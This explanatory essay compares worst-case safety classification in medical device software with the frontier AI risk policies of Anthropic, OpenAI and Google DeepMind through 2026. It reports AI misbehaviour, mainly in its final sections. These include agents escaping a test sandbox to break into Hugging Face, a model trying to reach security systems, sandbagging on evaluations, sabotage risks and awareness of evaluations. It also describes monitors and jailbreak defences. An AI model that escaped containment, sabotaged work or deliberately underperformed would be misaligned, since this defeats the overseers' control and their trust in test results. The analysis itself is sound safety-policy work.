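This method depends on engineers rating severity correctly. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended activation as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter the problem. Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

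The MCAS software worked as specified, so more rigorous coding alone would not have prevented the crashes. A catastrophic rating should have prevented them, because the rules prohibit designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing had relied on the pilots as a control outside the software, much as a pump manufacturer may now rely on a nurse.

### Does the 100% assumption exaggerate the risk?

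The Johner Institute argues that one test that produces the right output refutes the 100% figure. It adds that human errors are also hard to estimate, yet nobody would assume that users always make them. In its view, a manufacturer that develops new software professionally and tests nearly all of the relevant code can assume a failure in at most 1% of uses. For software with a good record in service, it suggests a figure at least ten times lower.

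About 300 clean trials could support the 1% figure if they resemble real use. But if the syringe pump gives 1,000 treatments a year, a 1% ceiling allows ten failures a year, far too many when any of them could kill. Counting defects does not help much either. The institute cites estimates that Windows XP contained more than a million defects and still ran for an average of 300 hours between failures.

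The criticism is stronger where manufacturers carry the 100% figure into the rest of their risk analysis. Many rate severity and probability from 1 to 5 and look up the result in a chart. In *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304*, on a forum for quality managers, Manchikanti describes giving every software hazard the highest probability rating, "Frequent". Another forum user, Agent J, was unsure whether judging a software fault on severity alone meant using the chart's highest probability, its lowest or something in between.

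If the probability rating stays at 5 whatever the programmers do, better code cannot improve the score. A manufacturer that follows the chart then has a reason to add guards and alarms but not to remove faults. The problem is worst for stand-alone software, because there is no machine to add a guard to.

Georg Heidenreich, who took part in the standard's working group, replies that the assumption was meant only for choosing the safety class, not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* also says that setting the probability of harm at 100% is a misunderstanding.

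The 2015 wording supports Heidenreich, although the old sentence was easy to misread. The reply also leaves in place some of the emphasis on controls outside the software, for good reasons. BSI's *Medical device software guidance on the application of ISO 14971* explains that software is not itself a hazard, and that much of the work is finding points at which to interrupt the events leading to harm. The Therac-20's hardware circuits interrupted such events even though no one knew the software was faulty.

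### What a higher class buys

For class A software, a manufacturer writes down the requirements, tests the complete system against them and records the known defects. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks of each unit and how the units work together. Class C adds a design for every unit and interface, detailed enough for a programmer to implement it correctly. IEC did not require system testing for class A until 2015.

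A class C label is evidence of careful development, not of a measured failure rate, because auditors check compliance by inspecting documents and assessing how the manufacturer did the work. Manufacturers of older software can use a shorter route, reviewing incident reports and filling the most important gaps in the documentation. The incident record can spare them some paperwork, but they still assign the class in the usual way.

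The Johner Institute thinks most manufacturers should meet the class C requirements, because professional developers would do most of the work anyway and arguing about the class can take more time than a lower class would save. The institute reported in October 2025 that a draft second edition of the standard would reduce the three classes to two.

The institute's advice fits the break-even calculation if the classes differ little in cost. But for very rare failures, nobody can directly measure the share of harm that the extra work prevents, because comparing class B and class C programs would require the same impossibly long tests.

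## Anthropic: stronger safeguards unless a model is shown to fall short

Under the 2006 medical standard, software started in the top class and the manufacturer had to justify a lower one. The AI company Anthropic later adopted a similar presumption for its Claude models in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's risk tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), are loosely modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. At ASL-2, the baseline, the company trains models to refuse dangerous requests and guards against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds filters and security meant to stop more sophisticated attackers, such as terrorists and organised criminals.

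### The sixfold safety margin of 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". A model stayed at ASL-2 until a test showed a warning sign of dangerous ability.

A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. It also aimed to have the tests trigger when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

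Suppose, with invented numbers, that models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the tests should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and its next test comes at 396. It fails, but it is still below 600, so the company has some room to continue training while it finishes its evaluation. With a threefold margin, the danger would begin at 300 units, before the second test.

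To build such a margin, testers need to know how a model with one sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score. They had no dangerous model to compare with, and no reliable formula linking compute to the ability to help make a weapon. In an October 2024 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had used observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly.

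According to the same entry, some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Weak elicitation reduces a safety margin because the model is more capable than the tests indicate.

The company dropped the sixfold figure that month, in version 2.0, and replaced it with informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of testing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise margin required.

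### The company has to make the case

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also shifted the burden of proof. A model could now stay at ASL-2 only if evidence showed that its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, whereas the first version had required a warning sign to move it up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, set a worst-case assumption about a model's ability when that evidence was missing. If the company was "unable to make the required showing", it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

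The company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible techniques for improving it advanced surprisingly fast. The case had four parts:

1. Identify the most likely and most serious ways to cause harm with the model, and argue that no important one is missing.
2. Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that its failures do not come from the design of the tests.
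3. Show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get useful help from a version without safety training, because an attacker might bypass that training or steal the model.
4. Forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests.

Suppose a model fails a test on obtaining a virus. If the testers used a version trained to refuse such requests, they learn little about the model's ability. Even if a version without that training also fails, the company has to consider whether someone with better tools could make the model succeed three months later.

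The policy anticipated a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. Because of this uncertainty, the company would apply the stronger safeguards during that period.

The presumption had limits. Anthropic ran the full assessment only on a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in elicitation. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who ran the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it accountable, but did not need approval from either. A medical manufacturer, by contrast, has to convince an outside auditor. The policy also gave no number for "unlikely" or "sufficiently",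 so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about the tier.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic first moved a model up a tier under this presumption in May 2025. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

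The company had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below this threshold to release under ASL-2. But that model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. After its launch, the company decided to prepare stronger protections for its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined they were necessary.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks about acquiring viruses, and was better at using tools and carrying out long sequences of work. It also behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

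These results did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out. It did rule out the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state with its own experts. These positions are consistent because a model may be able to teach a beginner without adding much to what a team of specialists already knows.

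Outsiders could check little of this, because the company withheld the details of the attacks it had considered. Publishing them might encourage someone to try. In an interview quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said more bluntly that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

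### The safeguards and the way back down

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are AI models that monitor what users ask and what Claude answers and block a narrow class of harmful information. To train them, Anthropic wrote out prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

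The classifiers mainly protect against universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic's experts thought an attacker would need help over a long period, through many steps that often fail. A single leaked fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent, therefore matters much less than a universal jailbreak. The company also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, looked for them in past traffic and on black markets, and aimed to block new ones within days or weeks.

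Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the secure computers. For a hypothetical model whose weights fill a terabyte, a limit of 10 megabytes per second would make the theft take about 28 hours, giving security staff time to notice it.

Anthropic announced the measures as provisional and said it would continue testing Opus 4. If it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold, it might remove or adjust them. This partly addresses the problem of drift to the top tier, because the public could see that Opus 4 was there by default. But the company set no date for finishing the tests and did not specify what result would be enough to change the measures.

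By February 2026, the evidence needed to return to weaker safeguards had become harder to get. Claude models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue strongly that any of them posed a low risk. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity" in its account of the policy's third version.

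The company also judged that ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost. Under the break-even calculation, low-cost safeguards are worth having even if the harm is very unlikely, so the company sacrificed little by applying the stronger safeguards by default.

### Commitments loosened before the release

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests for its warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, pointed out that the policy still lacked those tests.

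A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The company later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both statements were true, but neither supplied the missing tests. According to the changelog, the company dropped the promise in March 2025 because thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and committed instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

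This affected the Opus 4 decision because a company can rule out a level more convincingly when it has already published the test for that level. Anthropic had also not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards, so if it had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, the presumption would have required it to apply a standard that did not yet exist.

A commenter on a repost of the Obsolete article pointed out another change, made about a week before the release, which a second commenter considered the more significant retreat. ASL-3 security had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

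The company argued that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is a reasonable argument about probability but a weaker one about the worst credible harm, because one employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model, and the company could not take it back.

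### Ruling out research ability becomes a matter of judgement

The policy also had thresholds for AI research, because a model that can do such work might speed up the development of more dangerous models. A model would reach the first threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. In 2025 Anthropic could easily rule this out by showing that a model could not do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, evaluators have to assess the rest of the job, including skills that are hard to test, such as deciding which failed experiment is worth repeating.

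On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The company therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Such reports cover the risk that a model might deliberately undermine the work it is given, for example by manipulating its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

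For a model above AI R&D-4, the policy required ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, and a sabotage report covers much of what the written case had to include. The company was therefore meeting much of what the higher tier required without saying that the model belonged there.

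This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful case because an error about the tier then matters less, but it is hard to reconcile with the presumption in favor of stronger safeguards. The May 2025 text required evidence that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold even after foreseeable improvements. The February statement that Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold" is a weaker claim, and Anthropic was already saying that confidence in it was hard to achieve.

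### What version 3.0 replaced

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations mostly require a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models will not significantly increase the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic aims to meet some of them but says it cannot commit unconditionally to following them on its own.

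The table compares the policy of May 2025 with version 3.4, the latest, which took effect in July 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Company cannot show that a model is below a threshold | Treats the model as above it | No automatic consequence; a Risk Report gives the company's view |
| Model can help beginners with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or stronger |
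| Model reaches the next weapons threshold | ASL-4 safeguards expected, details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
| Required safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, or withdrawal of the model | Promise to delay in two specified situations |

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They describe its models' abilities and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for safety work, which the company calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

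The company promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over all competitors, or if all relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not replace the company's researchers would trigger neither promise.

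In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic rejected the idea that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would make the same risk from Claude acceptable. The policy now allows the company to argue that its own models add relatively little to the danger others already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

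The 2023 text allowed a substantial loosening of its restrictions in an emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. The new version also makes an exception for ordinary commercial competition.

### Two accounts of the rewrite

In defending its new policy, Anthropic credits the old one with making it build better classifiers and encouraging other companies to adopt similar frameworks. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the results were ambiguous and persuaded few people. Governments moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help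 from national security agencies.

Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the old levels were meant to bind the company, so that it would either do something expensive or have to admit that it had not. He objects that the new policy has no test a model must pass before release. He responds to the promise of a strong argument by remarking that "they decide what is a good argument", and that a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake. He accepts that Anthropic cares about safety but calls the document a plan of action rather than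 a set of commitments.

Anthropic can do more than the policy requires. A revision in April made clear that the company may pause development in any circumstances, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" a pause even outside the two specified situations. This doesn't answer Zvi's criticism, because a company is free to pause without any policy. He worries that Anthropic will no longer prepare for a pause. The 2023 version committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford to stop training.

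The difficulty of meeting the next level's safeguards explains Anthropic's decision to drop the old presumption better than the ambiguity of the tests does. Moving up a level by default was feasible when it meant adding classifiers and better security, but if nobody can build the required safeguards, the same default in effect requires the company to stop. The presumption was designed for ambiguous cases, and by the company's own account it had worked in them, since the company applied the safeguards each time. The ambiguity did weaken the company's attempt to persuade others.

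### Revisions from April to July 2026

Most of the later changes concern oversight and the research threshold. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. Without such a demand, Anthropic must get a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. In July, the company narrowed the internal audience for fully unredacted reports from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

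Anthropic now considers the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if more computing power and better methods each usually bring a threefold gain per year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

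In July Anthropic added that a steady overall rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. If the usual sources of improvement run out and AI only makes up the difference, the company expects the trend to continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Replacing an entire research staff is a much higher bar than automating one entry-level job, so the company can rule it out more easily. Concern about sabotage moved to a separate threshold, which applies once a company relies heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. That threshold is lower, but crossing it leads mainly to analysis in a Risk Report.

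### Judgements near the threshold for novel weapons

The company now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can help a person with basic training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Under version 3.4, a model reaches CB-2 if it enables a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

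In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 abilities but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Both statements can be true under the 2026 wording, because a model can speed up a strong team without replacing its best scientist. They would have been harder to reconcile under the 2025 policy, which set the CBRN-4 threshold at substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme. If a company could not show that its model was well below that threshold, it had to treat the model as above it. It is hard to see how "much less clear" could have met that standard.

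In July the company put Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 as well. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the counterpart of Mythos 5 for general customers. If a stronger model falls short of a threshold, a weaker one probably does too, unless it is better at biology. But any error in the judgement about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, this time "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the public evidence depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. Evaluations with human participants test more directly whether a model can take an expert's place, but they are slow,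 and Anthropic had already found that newer models tend to overtake the ones being studied before slow studies are finished.

This evidence supports a best guess that the Mythos models are below CB-2, but it does not rule out that they are above it, and the company does not claim otherwise. Whether they belong in the lower tier therefore depends on which policy one applies. Under the current policy, the company has to state what it believes, and it has done so candidly. On the published evidence, the 2025 policy would probably have put both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the higher tier.

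For ordinary customers, the difference is smaller than the labels suggest. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because harmful requests can look like ordinary research. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions sent users to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. Blocking this much comes close to the company's plan for a CB-2 model, to apply ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses.

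The tier matters more for the security of the model's weights. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-resourced thieves, but it has not committed to reaching that level alone. Filters that block biology questions give no protection against someone who steals Mythos 5 and runs it without them, and Anthropic thinks the unfiltered model could significantly help a well-resourced attacker.

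## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: acting before a threshold is confirmed

Anthropic added a presumption of danger to its policy in 2024 and removed it in 2026. OpenAI's policy contains no such presumption, but the company has treated three models as if they had crossed a threshold before it could confirm that they had. In the third case, its policy required it to stop development. Google DeepMind acts early by setting a warning level below each threshold.

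### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds for each of three kinds of ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent.

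| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to make a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
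| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model with High capability needs tight security during development. Before releasing a model with High capability in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before using a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model acting on its own.

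A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework does not list safeguards for this level. It requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 framework allows the release of models rated High if they have safeguards, so it matters how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A contemporary critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance and so committed OpenAI to little.

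OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold

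Under section 3.3 of the framework, OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it decides beforehand what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best settings and tools available.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can do one of three things:

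1. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards.
2. It can find that the model has not crossed the threshold, if the scores stayed below the indicative levels.
3. It can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts.

The group uses "holistic judgment", so a high score alone does not determine the outcome. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

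If the evidence is inconclusive, OpenAI's framework provides for more research but doesn't specify the model's tier in the meantime. Two other provisions make the process more cautious. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because elicitation keeps improving. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, though this is a weaker promise than having the safeguards in place.

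### A danger has to be measurable

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means someone can identify a causal path to the harm, which is close to the definition of a credible harm. "Measurable" means OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.

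A danger that doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking becomes a Research Category. OpenAI promises to study it, try to develop tests and publish summaries where feasible, but sets no High or Critical threshold for it. The 2025 version of the framework put five dangers in this group, including a model's ability to survive and spread on its own, to undermine its safeguards, and to help make nuclear or radiological weapons.

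OpenAI's framework sets tiers only for abilities that can be measured, which conflicts with the worst-case rule. Suppose two abilities could each lead to thousands of deaths by a credible path, but researchers have a good test for only one. The worst-case rule would put a model that might have the untested ability in the higher tier, while OpenAI's framework has no tiers for that ability. The company also has less reason to develop the missing test, since a successful one could bring new restrictions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi lists the framework's restriction to named and measurable dangers among his fundamental disagreements with it.

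The criterion has a practical defence, because a model placed in a high tier for an ability nobody can measure might never leave it, which is the problem of drift to the top tier. Some Research Categories also have consequences. For example, OpenAI has to report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model is High in any tracked area. And OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the Research Categories not only because it couldn't study them fully without classified information, but also for other reasons, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. But these reasons support a review date or lighter temporary safeguards better than they support having no tier.

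OpenAI treats sandbagging in nearly the opposite way. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI suggests either finding a test method that overcomes the problem or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, and solving 60 would indicate a dangerous ability. If its written reasoning suggests that it failed 20 of the others on purpose, the upper bound on its true score is 65, which is above the threshold. If testers cannot tell which of its 55 failures were deliberate, the only safe bound is 100. The company would then have to assume that the model has the ability, as Anthropic did under its old presumption.

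The same kind of ignorance can therefore have opposite effects, because doubt about a test result can move a model up a tier, while a danger with no test is left out of the tiers altogether.

### Two precautionary decisions

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company outlined stronger safeguards and wider testing in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a virtual computer by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High and turned on the safeguards for that level.

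OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. OpenAI has added to its cyber safeguards with every launch since, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

In both cases, as with Claude Opus 4, the company applied the higher tier while it was still an open question whether the model belonged there. This was a fairly small burden because a High model can still be sold. The main drawbacks were extra monitoring and refused requests, some of them from legitimate users. In cybersecurity, those users include defenders, who look for the same flaws as attackers.

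The framework allowed these decisions but did not require them. If OpenAI had released either model as below High, an outsider could have called this imprudent but would have struggled to show that it broke the policy.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. The company's early warning tests use a lower alert threshold. A model that reaches this alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

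The gap between the alert level and the threshold serves the same purpose as the safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The faster scores rise between rounds of testing, the lower the alert level must be set.

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged the model to be still below the critical level, but thought a revised version might reach it within a few months. The company released the model and sped up its work on safeguards.

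OpenAI would have treated a model in this position as High under the approach it later took to GPT-5.3-Codex, provided it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. An alert gives a company time to prepare but leaves the model in the lower tier. This works well if the company is confident that the current model is below the critical level and is worried only about the next model. It gives less protection if the tests have underestimated the current model. To decide where to set the alert, a company also has to forecast how fast scores will rise, which Anthropic found it could not do precisely.

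### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was preparing to release a more advanced model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after expert assessments and several days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

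OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), every use of Astra required the company's strictest security, including stronger isolation from the internet, and a significant number of research tasks were still on hold because their systems did not comply.

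OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It already required monitors when its most capable models used tools in training or tests. After 7 August it required them whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watched. OpenAI accepted this substantial increase because of an ability it had not yet confirmed.

The monitoring system has its own small worst-case rule. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At that point OpenAI doesn't know how likely the alarm is to be real or how much damage the model might do, so the work stops until someone finds out.

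OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for slowing down, and later linked the pause to the break-in. The stricter rules for Astra are therefore better evidence than the pause of what the interim assumption changed.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, which runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

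Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's rights and gained full control.

The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the published examples come from browser software and an operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have chosen the higher classification despite some remaining doubt. It reached its finding 25 days after first saying it could not rule the threshold out. If it had waited for the finding before tightening security, its staff would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

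### The safeguards and the release

OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average. OpenAI therefore also relied on classifiers that block harmful requests, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, and limits on who could use the most dangerous abilities.

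It also tested whether Astra would misbehave without being asked. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, testers gave models very hard or impossible tasks and left the surrounding security systems as a tempting target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get at those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, even 300 clean tests would not rule out a rate of 1%. The result also depends on Astra not having recognised the test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them.

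On 3 September OpenAI began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

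### Did OpenAI halt development?

Fortune (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached Critical. OpenAI slowed development of Astra but never stopped it entirely. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. That run had resumed by the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical four days later.

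OpenAI can argue that it complied. The instruction to halt applies only until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and by 1 September it had imposed new requirements and described many of them publicly. On this reading, OpenAI had met the condition for lifting the halt before the designation that would have triggered it.

The argument is weaker for the period after 7 August. Under a presumption like Anthropic's old one, OpenAI would have had to treat Astra as Critical from that day, and its framework still contained no Critical standard. OpenAI instead applied stricter rules to each research task and let the tasks that met them continue. This reduced the danger but did not halt the research. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) similarly observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work without stopping.

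OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 1 September the company was still citing the April 2025 version. The new safeguards may be as good as a revised framework would have required, but OpenAI was writing the standard while deciding whether it had met it. It is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company has published a standard than whether its unpublished requirements are strict enough.

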